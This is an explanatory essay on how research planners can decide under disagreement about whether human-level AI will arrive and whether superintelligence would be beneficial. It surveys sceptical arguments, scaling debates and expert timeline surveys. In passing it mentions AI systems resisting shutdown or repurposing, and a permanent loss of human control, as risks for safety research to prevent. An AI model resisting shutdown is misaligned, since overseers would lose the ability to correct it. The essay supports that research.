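# Planning research under disagreement about whether strong AI is achievable and whether superintelligence would be beneficial

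## What is in dispute, and what does a research planner have to decide?

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether anyone will ever build a machine that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. They also disagree about whether such a machine, or a far more capable successor, would be good for humanity. Research planners cannot wait for these disputes to end. Every year, students choose thesis topics, laboratories hire and funders award grants, and each of those decisions rests on some view of where AI is going, even if nobody has stated it.

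The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of powerful technologies, describes both disputes in its introductory page *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence*. Some people question whether "strong AI" (AI that outperforms humans at nearly every cognitive task) will ever exist, and others insist that superintelligent AI is certain to be beneficial. The institute accepts that either group could be right, but adds that an AI system could also cause great harm, intentionally or not. It concludes that research today will help people prepare for and prevent such harm. The institute's *AI FAQ* (2015) argues more explicitly that research is worth starting now because machines that match people at every cognitive task would have a huge effect on humanity, even though nobody knows when, or even if, they will exist.

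Research is worthwhile either way, but that can mean two things: that the research will be useful whichever group turns out to be right, or that it is a sensible bet while nobody knows who is right, even though the money will have bought little if strong AI never comes. For research that concerns only superintelligence, the institute's argument supports only the second, weaker claim, because a method for controlling a superintelligent machine has no obvious use if no such machine exists.

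The stronger claim does hold for much of what the Future of Life Institute requested in its open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), which Galef (2015) announced on 11 January 2015 in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*. The letter contains no forecast of human-level AI. Its signatories recommend more research to make increasingly capable systems "robust and beneficial", which they explain as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do." More than 11,000 people have signed, including Yann LeCun, who then ran Facebook's AI laboratory and has often dismissed fears of an AI takeover, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who has spent much of his career warning of one. Both could sign because the wording does not depend on which of them is right.

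The research agenda behind the letter does depend in part on whether human-level AI is achievable. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) divides its proposals into short-term and long-term work. The short-term work includes legal liability for self-driving cars, the effect of automation on wages, and mathematical proof that software meets its specification. Someone who thinks human-level AI is unachievable can support all of it. The long-term work includes designing systems that do not resist being shut down or given a new purpose. According to the paper, this extra work makes sense if there is a non-negligible chance that AI with human-like breadth will arrive in the foreseeable future.

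People who disagreed about forecasts had previously agreed on research. Russell and colleagues quote a panel that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence convened in 2008–09. Its members were mostly sceptical of an "intelligence explosion", a runaway process in which AI systems design ever better AI systems. They still wanted more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex programs, and a proper definition of "intelligence explosion" so that its likelihood could become clearer.

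The Future of Life Institute's introductory page favours speeding up safety research over impeding the technology, but the institute has since called for restrictions. In October 2025 it organised a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably, according to Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). Safety research would still be needed under such a prohibition, because someone would have to produce the evidence for a consensus.

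### Two questions, two probabilities

In an interview that Davey (2017) posted as *Transcript*, Max Tegmark, the institute's president, separates two disputes. The first is about when, if ever, AI will surpass people across the board. Some leading researchers say never, or not for hundreds of years, and others say decades. The second is about what happens afterwards. Those Tegmark calls "digital utopians" regard advanced AI as the natural next step in evolution and almost sure to turn out fine. Others in the field think it could be the best thing ever to happen and could also cause huge problems.

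Under the second dispute, Tegmark also mentions people who are relaxed because they expect machines to remain tools that never get far beyond human ability. This view belongs under the first dispute, because these people doubt that there will be superintelligence and have no particular view of how a world with it would go. The mistake is easy to make, since someone might naturally say "I'm not worried about superintelligence" either because they doubt it will arrive or because they expect it to go well. A planner who hears only that sentence learns very little.

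The remedy is to ask for two probabilities. The first is the probability that the technology arrives by some date. The second is the probability of disaster on the supposition that it does arrive, which mathematicians call a conditional probability and write with a vertical bar for "given". Multiplying them gives the overall chance of a disaster that comes about in this way:

P(disaster) = P(arrival) × P(disaster | arrival)

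Different evidence bears on whether strong AI is achievable and whether superintelligence would be beneficial. The pace of progress and the limits of current methods bear on the first question. The second turns partly on whether engineers can give a machine the goals they intend and whether people could correct it afterwards. Someone may have studied one question closely and hardly thought about the other. A person can also hold a firm view on whether superintelligence would be beneficial while thinking it unlikely to be built, just as an engineer may be sure that a dam would not survive a large earthquake but doubt that one will happen.

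The multiplication works even if the two factors are not independent. An early arrival might be more dangerous than a late one because it leaves less time to prepare. If someone thinks early and late arrival are equally likely, and puts the chance of disaster at 40% if it is early and 20% if it is late, their conditional probability is the average, 30%, and the formula still holds. But the average leaves out the difference between the two cases, which matters to anyone deciding which of them to prepare for.

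### What the terms mean

"Strong AI" has two meanings. In the older sense, which Searle used in *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980), it is the thesis that a suitably programmed computer really is a mind. Searle used "weak AI" for the more cautious view that computers are a powerful tool for studying the mind. On that view, as Müller explains in *Philosophy of AI*, a program only simulates mental states.

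Searle rejected strong AI with an argument known as the Chinese room. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows written rules to answer messages in Chinese. The rules are so good that people outside take the answers for those of a native speaker. The person still understands no Chinese, and Searle concluded that a computer running the same rules would not either.

Philosophers still argue about whether that conclusion follows, but the dispute hardly matters for research planning, because the argument sets no limit on what a machine can do. Searle stipulates that the room gives perfect answers. So a follower of Searle can deny that strong AI is possible in the first sense and still expect it within ten years in the second. The Future of Life Institute uses the second sense, AI that matches or beats people at most or all intellectual work. The institute points out that if a driverless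 car hits you, it makes no difference to you whether the car feels conscious.

"Human-level AI", meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do, is a clearer name for the second sense. Many writers call it "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, but their definitions vary, sometimes within one organisation. In its FAQ, the Future of Life Institute describes general AI as able to "replicate most or all human capabilities", roughly at or above human level, but on its introductory page it requires a machine to outperform humans at nearly every cognitive task. A system that only equalled people would fit the FAQ's definition but not the introductory page's. Forecasters who seem to disagree about when AGI will arrive may therefore only be using different definitions.

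Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best people in nearly all intellectual work. Definitions of this term also differ, and *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) uses a somewhat weaker one, AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The usual argument that human-level AI would lead to superintelligence goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who pointed out in 1965 that designing AI systems is itself an intellectual task. A machine that did it better than people could design a better machine, which could design a better one, and so on. Someone can accept human-level AI but doubt this step, as most of the 2008–09 panel did. The institute's first group doubts strong AI and its second is confident about superintelligence, so they are not quite talking about the same kind of machine.

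A credence is the probability a person gives to a claim. Someone with a credence of 5% in human-level AI by a certain date is as confident of it as of drawing a red ball, blindfolded, from a bag of 5 red balls and 95 white ones. Two careful people can reach different credences from the same evidence, and a research planner faces that kind of disagreement here.

The expected value of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible results, each multiplied by the probability the planner assigns to it. Suppose one grant would save 60 lives for certain, and another has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives and a 90% chance of saving nobody. The second has an expected value of 0.10 × 1,000 = 100 lives, so by this measure it is the better grant. Müller gives the general rule from classical decision theory that a rational agent should always try to maximise expected utility, where utility measures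 how much the agent values each result. Many people are reluctant to follow this rule when the probabilities are very small and the stakes very large, as they are in some arguments about AI.

### Ana, Ben and Chen

Three imaginary researchers can illustrate how the probabilities of arrival and disaster combine. Their figures are invented to keep the arithmetic easy and are not estimates. "Arrival" means human-level AI exists within 30 years. "Disaster" means a global catastrophe, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. The probability of disaster given arrival covers everything that might follow from arrival, including superintelligence.

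Ana thinks there is a 5% chance that human-level AI will arrive, and a 30% chance of disaster if it does. Ben puts the chance of arrival at 90% and the chance of disaster, if it arrives, at 2%. Chen agrees with Ben about the chance of arrival and with Ana about the chance of disaster.

| | Arrival within 30 years | Disaster if it arrives | No arrival | Arrival without disaster | Arrival and disaster |
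|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5% | 30% | 95% | 3.5% | 1.5% |
| Ben | 90% | 2% | 10% | 88.2% | 1.8% |
| Chen | 90% | 30% | 10% | 63% | 27% |

Ana and Ben give the danger nearly the same probability, 1.5% and 1.8%, but for opposite reasons. Ana thinks the most likely future has no human-level AI, while Ben thinks the most likely one has a lot of it and goes well. Chen, who differs from each of them on only one question, puts the danger at 27%, which is 18 times Ana's figure and 15 times Ben's.

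Ana and Ben's near-agreement is also fragile. If a new system persuaded all three people to put the chance of arrival at 95%, Ben's estimate of the overall risk would rise from 1.8% to 1.9%, while Ana's would jump from 1.5% to 28.5%, the same as Chen's. If instead the arrival estimates stayed at their original values and experiments convinced everyone that the chance of disaster after arrival was only 2%, Chen's estimate would fall from 27% to 1.8% and Ana's to 0.1%, while Ben's would not change. A funder who had asked only for each person's overall level of concern would have grouped Ana and Ben together, and would be surprised that they reacted so differently.

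Ana and Ben would also resist a grant for safety research for different reasons. Ana thinks the machine will probably never exist, while Ben thinks it will probably be fine. Evidence of rapid progress addresses Ana's objection but not Ben's.

Ana and Ben hold milder views than the people described in the Future of Life Institute's statement. Someone certain that strong AI will never exist sets the first factor to zero, and someone who thinks a good result is guaranteed sets the second to zero. Either zero makes the product zero, which leaves no risk for research to lower. Ana's 5% and Ben's 2% are small but not zero, so research might still lower the risk. Ana's 1.5% also excludes any disaster after the 30-year limit, even though she might think human-level AI quite likely within 200 years.

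### The planner's choices

Even after assigning credences to all the disputed claims, a planner, whether a researcher, a laboratory or a funder, still has to make four choices to decide what to work on.

1. Whether to work on advanced AI at all. The same money and talent could go to the faults of present-day AI, or to something else entirely, such as medicine. The answer depends on the size of the danger, on how much research could reduce it, and on what the alternatives would achieve. Russell and colleagues compare a modest investment to home insurance, which people buy without expecting a fire.

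2. Which scenario to work for. A scenario is one way things could go, such as early arrival, late arrival or none. According to the Future of Life Institute, the AI researcher Andrew Ng cares about safety but puts short-term problems first because he expects advanced AI to take longer. That is a natural way to choose, but the most probable scenario is not always the one where work does the most good. Ana gives 95% to a future without human-level AI, and research that is useful only for controlling such AI can matter only in the other 5%.

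3. When to do the work. Tegmark, in Davey's transcript, argues that an answer nobody needs for 30 years may take 30 years to find. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, reported that most experts thought human-level AI decades away at least, and held that researchers would need all of that time. The interval may since have shrunk, for Hardin writes that leading experts expect even superintelligence in less than ten years. On the other side, work that starts too early may be aimed at a kind of machine nobody ends up building.

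4. Who should do it. A researcher has one career and can master perhaps two or three subjects in it, while a large funder can pay for dozens of projects that rest on incompatible forecasts. Skills matter too: the 2015 letter calls on economists, lawyers, philosophers and security specialists as well as AI researchers. Ana may be right to stay in her present field even if some of her colleagues should move into safety research, and a funder who shares her credences exactly might still pay them to do it.

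## What reasons are there to think human-level AI is impossible or far off?

People who doubt that human-level AI will arrive soon have different reasons. Some believe no computer program could ever do what a human mind does. Others believe a machine could, but not with today's methods. Others expect very capable machines but think factories, organisations or the difficulty of research will hold them back. Ana's 5% could rest on any of these views, and different evidence would change her mind in each case.

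### Arguments that it is impossible in principle

In 1957 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965) compared such predictions with what the programs of the day could do. The chess program that Simon had helped to write lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves in 1960. Dreyfus found early success followed by stagnation in game playing, problem solving, language translation and pattern recognition.

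Dreyfus explained the pattern by arguing that people rely on abilities that do not consist in following explicit rules, such as noticing things at the edge of attention, picking out what is essential in a situation and tolerating ambiguity. A digital computer, he argued, can do only what a programmer can spell out, so it will fail at any task that needs those abilities. He did not rule out machines that could succeed, but said they would have to be "computers of an entirely different sort", for which the human brain was the only prototype.

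The best reply is that programmers no longer have to spell out the rules. A neural network learns from examples by adjusting the strengths of many connections, and it can acquire a skill that nobody knows how to put into words. Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart accepted part of this in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988). They suggested that common sense may be a matter of knowing what to do in a vast number of special cases, as a child learns about liquids by playing with them for years, and they agreed that neural networks do not require every subject to have a theory. They still worried about generalisation, because any set of examples fits many patterns, and people may agree on which one is reasonable only because they share needs, emotions and the same kind of body.

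In the lecture slides *Alchemy and AI*, Wollowski (2024) judged that neural networks outperformed people in every one of the four areas except problem solving. That exception has since weakened, because in September 2026 OpenAI published a solution that AI agents had found to one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* Dreyfus's 1965 argument still counts against hand-written rules, but it does not establish a limit on systems that learn.

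The physicist Roger Penrose argues that mathematical reasoning does not consist of running a computer program. He starts from a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. For any consistent set of axioms and rules that covers arithmetic and that a computer could apply, Gödel showed how to construct a true sentence that nobody can prove from that set. If a mathematician's reasoning amounted to applying such a set, the mathematician could not establish that sentence. But Penrose argues that a mathematician who follows Gödel's construction can see that the sentence is true.

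The weak step is the claim that the mathematician can see that the sentence is true. The sentence is true only if the axioms are consistent, and Gödel's construction proves the conditional statement "if these axioms are consistent, the sentence is true". A computer can prove that too. If a set of rules were complicated enough to match a human mathematician, nobody could inspect it and be sure that it never led to a contradiction. Mathematicians also make mistakes, and Gödel's theorem does not cover a reasoner whose beliefs are inconsistent.

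If Penrose is right, there is something that digital computers cannot do, but the limit might matter little in practice. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, notes that Penrose allows human thought to be a kind of computation that a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a digital computer) cannot perform. A machine might then perform it by using the same physics as the brain. Penrose's argument does not predict which theorems computers will fail to prove, so the mathematical results of 2026 do not refute it. For the same reason, the argument is compatible with a computer proving nearly everything mathematicians care about.

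A more recent argument comes from the theory of computational complexity, which studies how fast the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can collect perfect examples of human behaviour and use any learning method, present or future. Each example pairs a situation *s* with something a person did in it. Dr Ingenia must find a program *A*, no longer than some fixed length, that picks humanlike behaviour slightly more often than chance:

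Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

Here *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, *B_s* is the set of behaviours people might show in situation *s*, and *n* is the length of the situation's description. The margin ε(n) may shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than one divided by some fixed power of *n*. Dr Ingenia does not have to succeed every time.

Van Rooij and colleagues prove that no efficient method can do this, by linking it to a problem that the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had already shown to be intractable. The problem is to decide, given samples of data with yes-or-no labels, whether a short, fast program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. If Dr Ingenia had an efficient learning method, anyone could solve Hirahara's problem efficiently by running the method on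 the samples, testing the resulting program on fresh ones, and answering "predictable" if it beat chance. Since no efficient solution exists (on assumptions that most computer scientists accept but nobody has proved), Dr Ingenia cannot have such a method. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind.

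Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in this proof. The proof shows that no method can learn efficiently from every source of data that a computer could sample. Human behaviour is only one such source, and it is highly structured. People's chess moves, for instance, follow the rules of chess. The same proof would also imply that no machine can learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones, even though that task is easy. Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that human behaviour is learnable. A repaired proof would have to define "humanlike" precisely and show that human behaviour is among the hard cases.

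Van Rooij and colleagues expect AI systems to look humanlike in casual tests and fail strict ones, so impressive systems do not by themselves refute them. But human-level AI, in the sense that matters for research planning, need not be humanlike. Chess programs beat grandmasters with moves few people would consider, and a mathematical proof is correct regardless of who or what finds it. So a proof that machines cannot learn to imitate people, even if sound, would not show that they cannot learn to do the work people do.

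Dreyfus, Penrose and van Rooij and colleagues all argue for a limit on what some machines can do, whereas Searle's Chinese room argument concerns only whether a machine understands what it is doing, which no test of performance could settle. Its premises are that a program handles symbols purely by their form, and that form alone cannot supply meaning. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* describes the "systems reply", which holds that the person in the room is only one part of a system, and that the whole system may understand Chinese even if the person does not.

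### Arguments that present methods are not enough

Most of the current debate among AI researchers is about methods. In 2026, Guerzhoy restated well-known objections to language models in mathematical terms, and a surprisingly large number turned out to be claims about what such models can learn from a feasible amount of data. These claims depend on the method and the data, and experiments can provide evidence for or against them.

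Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, identify three questions that divide forecasters: whether larger versions of current systems will be enough for human-level AI, how quickly AI would spread through the economy, and how quickly it would keep improving after reaching human level. Language models drafted most of the report, while human researchers directed, checked and revised the work. Its division of the debate is useful anyway, but its factual claims are only as good as the studies behind them.

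The case that current methods will be enough starts from scaling laws. Kaplan and colleagues (2020), whom Sarma and colleagues cite, found that a language model's errors in predicting text fall in a regular way as developers add data and computing power. The pattern has held over several orders of magnitude. Sceptics can accept this and still doubt that better prediction of text leads to general intelligence.

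Yann LeCun gives one of the most detailed versions of that doubt. As Sarma and colleagues summarize it, he argues that models which generate text one piece at a time can never reach human level because they lack a model of the world, grounding in the senses and the ability to plan. His alternative, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, would learn abstract representations of the world by observing it. LeCun still thinks human-level AI is achievable, and in October 2024 he wrote that it "will take several years if not a decade" but could take much longer.

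The argument's premises are that human-level work requires a world model, which lets a system predict the effects of its actions, and that a system cannot get one by predicting text. The best reply disputes the second premise. As Guerzhoy points out, a large enough neural network can represent a very wide range of mechanisms, so the open question is whether it can learn a world model from text alone. Recent evidence makes this harder to rule out. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, gave general-purpose language models control of a simulated humanoid robot, and reported in *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026) that the best model succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. That is some evidence of planning in a physical setting, but the model failed 39 times even in a simulation, so LeCun's objection could still be right. The result is also weak evidence about learning from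 text alone, because developers now train their models in many other ways too.

A related objection is that AI systems generalise poorly. *The New Associationism (2026)* notes that these systems train on vastly more data than any person encounters and fail in ways that people do not. High test scores may hide the problem, because test questions often leak into the training data. François Chollet designed a set of abstract puzzles to resist memorisation, and by February 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had scored about 85% on them, according to Sarma and colleagues. They say it is unclear whether the score reflects better reasoning or better adaptation to that type of puzzle.

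New mathematics is a stronger test, because a model cannot have memorised a proof that nobody had written. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (October 2026), by Alman and Vassilevska Williams, refuted two standard assumptions about how long certain calculations must take. An Anthropic model had produced the proof, which they simplified and strengthened. This is strong evidence against the view that AI systems only recombine what they have seen. It is weaker evidence about what AI can do in work with no clear test of success. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan think AI's performance on such work is falling further behind its performance on checkable tasks.

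The third objection to present methods is that data will run out. Villalobos and colleagues (2024), another of RAND's sources, estimated that language models will use up the stock of high-quality public text between 2026 and 2032. If progress needs ever more human writing, it must then slow down. The reply is that developers can find substitutes, such as model-generated text or problems whose answers a computer can check. Results so far in 2026 show no sign of a halt, but that year is only the start of the estimated range. Substitutes that work in mathematics and programming also may not exist for subjects whose answers can't be checked automatically.

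The best-known measure of opinion comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), which also convened the panel of 2008–09. According to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025), a new panel of 24 researchers worked from summer 2024 to spring 2025 and collected the views of the wider field. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* reported that 76% of the 475 researchers surveyed thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up would achieve AGI. The question was about current AI approaches in general, although Live Science described it as one about large language models.

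The 76% may not be a share of all 475 respondents, because AAAI (2025) let them choose which topics to answer questions on. Only 31% chose the topic of AI with a physical body, for example. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics and just over half were in North America, according to The Decoder. They answered well over a year before the mathematical results of late 2026, which may have changed some minds.

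Even if the 76% figure were fully representative, it would not mean that most researchers think human-level AI is impossible or far off, because someone can expect scaling to fail and still expect a better method within five years. Much like LeCun, the AAAI panel argued in its chapter on AI with a physical body that an agent cannot learn how to act from text or video alone, but it saw "no intrinsic obstacles" to building embodied agents that match or exceed people.

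Recent successes don't show how much is left to do. Sarma and colleagues point out that a system that beats people in 80% of fields could be very close to human-level AI or very far from it, depending on what the other 20% contains.

### Arguments that other obstacles will slow it down

Some sceptics expect AI to become very capable but to change the world slowly. They argue that a new technology transforms an economy only after firms reorganise, regulators approve its use and someone builds the necessary equipment, which takes years however good the technology is. The economic historian Paul David (1990) found that electricity took decades to produce measurable productivity gains. Others reply that human-level AI would differ from electricity because it could do much of the adapting itself, learning on the job as a new employee does.

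The evidence on how useful AI is at work is mixed and goes out of date quickly. In a randomised trial that Sarma and colleagues cite, Becker and colleagues (2025) found that experienced programmers took 19% longer when using early-2025 AI tools, though they believed the tools had made them 20% faster. A year later the programmer Jarred Sumner, in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), described moving about 535,000 lines of code from one programming language to another in 11 days, with one engineer supervising an AI system. The two tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but the trial is a poor guide to what the newer tools can do.

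Figures for the whole economy fit the slow view better. Only a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). In *The state of AI in 2026*, McKinsey found that the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit remained at 37%. Current systems still need a lot of human help, so these figures cannot show how fast a system that needed none would spread.

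The speed of adoption matters more for planning research on some problems than on others. Slow adoption would give economists more time to study unemployment. It would help much less with controlling a dangerous system, which could exist in a laboratory long before most firms used anything like it. Sarma and colleagues note that if progress were rapid inside laboratories but adoption outside them were slow, the public would see little of what was happening.

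Slow progress in robotics would delay the automation of physical work, but it would not directly delay human-level AI, because the term covers only intellectual work. It could still slow its development indirectly, because AI research needs chips, power stations and buildings that people have to construct.

AI research may also become harder as the easier discoveries run out. Sarma and colleagues describe a view that a decade or more could pass between AI that fully automates research and superintelligence, either because extra work on algorithms brings diminishing gains or because progress depends on hardware, data or theoretical insights that AI cannot easily speed up. This view concerns progress after human-level AI, but a variant applies to reaching it. If current systems cannot reach human level and cannot invent the method that would, progress must wait for human researchers to discover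 it. However, some forecasters argue that even partial automation speeds up research, which leads to better automation.

Evidence on that point has changed quickly. Wijk and colleagues (2024), also cited by Sarma and colleagues, found that AI agents could beat human experts on short research-engineering tasks, but that people gained more from extra time. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) compared how well AI and human experts chose experiments on eight open-ended AI research tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human expert on each task. This weakens the claim that AI can write code but cannot judge which experiments are worth running. It does not show that AI can invent a new approach to the whole field, or that research will speed up overall, since researchers may need more and more automation just to maintain the current pace.

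Sarma and colleagues combine the three disagreements into four positions, which they regard as simplified types.

| Position | Main assumptions | Implied dates | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling maximalist | Current designs suffice with small improvements; AI spreads fast and speeds up research | Late 2020s to early 2030s | Invest urgently in safety; prepare for rapid change |
| Paradigm-shift advocate, nearer end | Scaling helps but needs specific new ideas; later gains are gradual | Mid-2030s to 2040s | Build capacity steadily; watch key indicators |
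| Paradigm-shift advocate, sceptical end | Deep learning has fundamental limits; a new approach is necessary | 2050s or later | Govern narrow AI; avoid the cost of over-preparing; fund varied approaches |
| Economic sceptic | Technical progress may be fast, but adoption is slow | Economic transformation in the 2040s or later; views on technical dates vary | Separate capability from impact; respond to job losses as they appear |

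An economic sceptic could share Ben's 90% credence in human-level AI within 30 years, because economic scepticism is about what happens after the technology arrives. Ana is closest to the sceptical end of the paradigm-shift group, but that position does not fully explain her 5%, because "2050s or later" leaves room for arrival before the 30 years end in 2056. To justify a figure that low, she would also need a reason to expect the new approach to take far longer than 30 years, or considerable confidence in one of the arguments that human-level AI is impossible on digital computers.

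## When do experts expect human-level AI?

Researchers' forecasts of when machines will match people depend heavily on the wording of the question. Their combined forecast falls in the 2040s when the question is about every human task, but near the end of the century or later when it is about every human job. A date is therefore of little use to a planner without knowing how the question was worded, who answered it and how their answers were combined.

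A person's timeline is their probability distribution over when a stated level of AI will arrive. Surveys usually summarize it as the year by which the probability of arrival reaches 50%.

*Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported an early survey from 2012 and 2013. The 170 people who answered came from two conferences, a Greek AI society, and a list of the field's most-cited authors. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that, by some time between 2040 and 2050, a machine could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person.

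In 2019 Zhang and colleagues put similar questions to authors from two leading machine learning conferences. They invited 2,652 people, of whom 524 took part, and the combined answer was a 50% chance by 2060. The later date does not show that researchers had lost confidence since 2013, because Zhang and colleagues asked different people about a different milestone. They also reworded the definition used in a 2016 survey. According to *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, this change makes many of their results hard to compare with that survey series too.

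### The survey of 2,778 authors

The 2016 survey belongs to the longest-running series, which Katja Grace leads at the research project AI Impacts. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes how her team recruited for the 2023 round by collecting the names of people who had published in 2022 at six leading AI venues. The team had 18,459 working email addresses and received 2,778 responses (15%). In a pilot, they offered payment to one random group of about a thousand people and nothing to another, and after comparing the response rates they offered everyone $50.

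Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025). Their main milestone is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists "when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers." They told respondents to ignore tasks in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, to "think feasibility, not adoption," and to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

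HLMI is harder to achieve than human-level AI because it includes physical work, such as rewiring an old house. An HLMI date used as a forecast of human-level AI will therefore tend to be too late.

From 1,714 answers, Grace and colleagues calculated a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. In their 2022 survey, those years were 2029 and 2060. The 50% date had moved only one year in the six years before the 2022 survey, then moved 13 years in the little more than a year between the two surveys, during which ChatGPT came out.

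Another 774 people answered a question about jobs instead of tasks. Full automation of labour in the survey means that, for any occupation, someone could build machines that do the work better and more cheaply than humans. The combined forecast was a 10% chance of this by 2037 and a 50% chance only by 2116.

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents results from the newer 2024 round of the survey. AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 responses, of which 1,580 remained after it removed people it had invited by mistake.

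| Answers collected | Respondents | 50% chance that machines can do every task | 50% chance that machines can do every job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The dates for tasks have become earlier in every round. The dates for jobs moved 28 years later, then 66 years earlier. Of 18 smaller, specific tasks that respondents had judged in 2016, 15 had later expected dates in the 2023 survey.

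Even the newest answers are two years old, and AI has advanced since then. In 2023, respondents also estimated when AI would be able to do each of 39 tasks, and they gave all but six at least a 50% chance within ten years. They expected solving a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics to take more than ten years, but AI agents solved one in September 2026, less than three years after the survey. This is a reason to treat the 2042 date for HLMI as a record of what researchers thought in 2024, though one early success does not show that the date is too late by a similar margin.

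### Tasks and jobs

The two dates given in 2023 seem inconsistent. A surgeon's job consists of tasks such as reading scans, cutting, stitching and talking to relatives. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do the surgeon's job too, and every other job. Full automation should therefore come at about the same time as HLMI or earlier, yet respondents put it 69 years later.

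Grace and colleagues told both groups to consider feasibility, not adoption, though some respondents may have considered adoption anyway. Sarma and colleagues say that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. That would be a sensible reason for a delay, but it doesn't fit the question as asked.

Grace and colleagues say they do not know the cause, but they point to two differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue undisturbed. Before answering about full automation, people considered four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and then named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. People who have just imagined the hardest job to automate may well give a later date for all jobs than people who have been thinking about "tasks" in general.

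A few eccentric answers can't explain the gap between the forecasts for HLMI and full automation. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) looks at the individual responses and reports that, among people who gave a probability for 20 years ahead, the median was 30% for HLMI and 2% for full automation.

A third estimate from the same survey is closer to the HLMI date. Grace and colleagues asked respondents how far their own area of AI had advanced towards human level since they began working in it, and projected that pace forward. The median projection reached human level in 19 years, compared with 24 years for HLMI and 93 for full automation. This gives some support to the earlier date, but the projection assumes that the remaining progress will be no harder than the progress so far, which many sceptics would deny.

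Adamczewski found that most reports of the survey mention only the HLMI date, 2047. A funder who relies on those reports would miss the researchers' other estimate, 2116.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

Grace and colleagues also varied the form of the question. They asked half the respondents for the years in which the chance of HLMI would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and the other half for the probability of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years.

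People's answers depended on the form of the question, which suggests that they don't have stable timelines in mind. The median person asked to name a year for a 50% chance said 20 years away. The median person asked for the probability within 20 years said 30%, where a consistent answer would have been 50%. When Grace and colleagues combined all the answers to each form, the 50% point was 17 years away for people who named years and 34 for people who gave probabilities. The same effect appeared in 2016 and 2022.

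Neither form of the question is obviously right. Asking for the year in which the chance will reach 90% assumes that it eventually will, which is awkward for anyone who suspects that HLMI may never come. A few respondents seem to have got round this by entering enormous numbers, since the mean answer for a 90% chance was about 457,000 years. But a list of dates that stretches 40 years ahead may suggest that a long wait is normal.

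The form of the question alone can produce a difference of 17 years, which is more than the whole shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. That shift is still real, because Grace and colleagues used both forms in both years and combined them in the same way. When different teams run the surveys, a difference between their results may come from the form of the questions.

### How the answers become one date

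None of the 1,714 people need have said 2047. Each of them gave three pairs of a year and a probability, and Grace and colleagues drew a smooth curve, from a family called the gamma distribution, as close as possible to the three points. The curve shows that person's probability that HLMI will exist by any given year. They then averaged the curves:

F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

Here F₁(t) is the first person's probability of arrival by year t, and n is the number of people. The headline date is the year when the average, F(t), reaches 50%.

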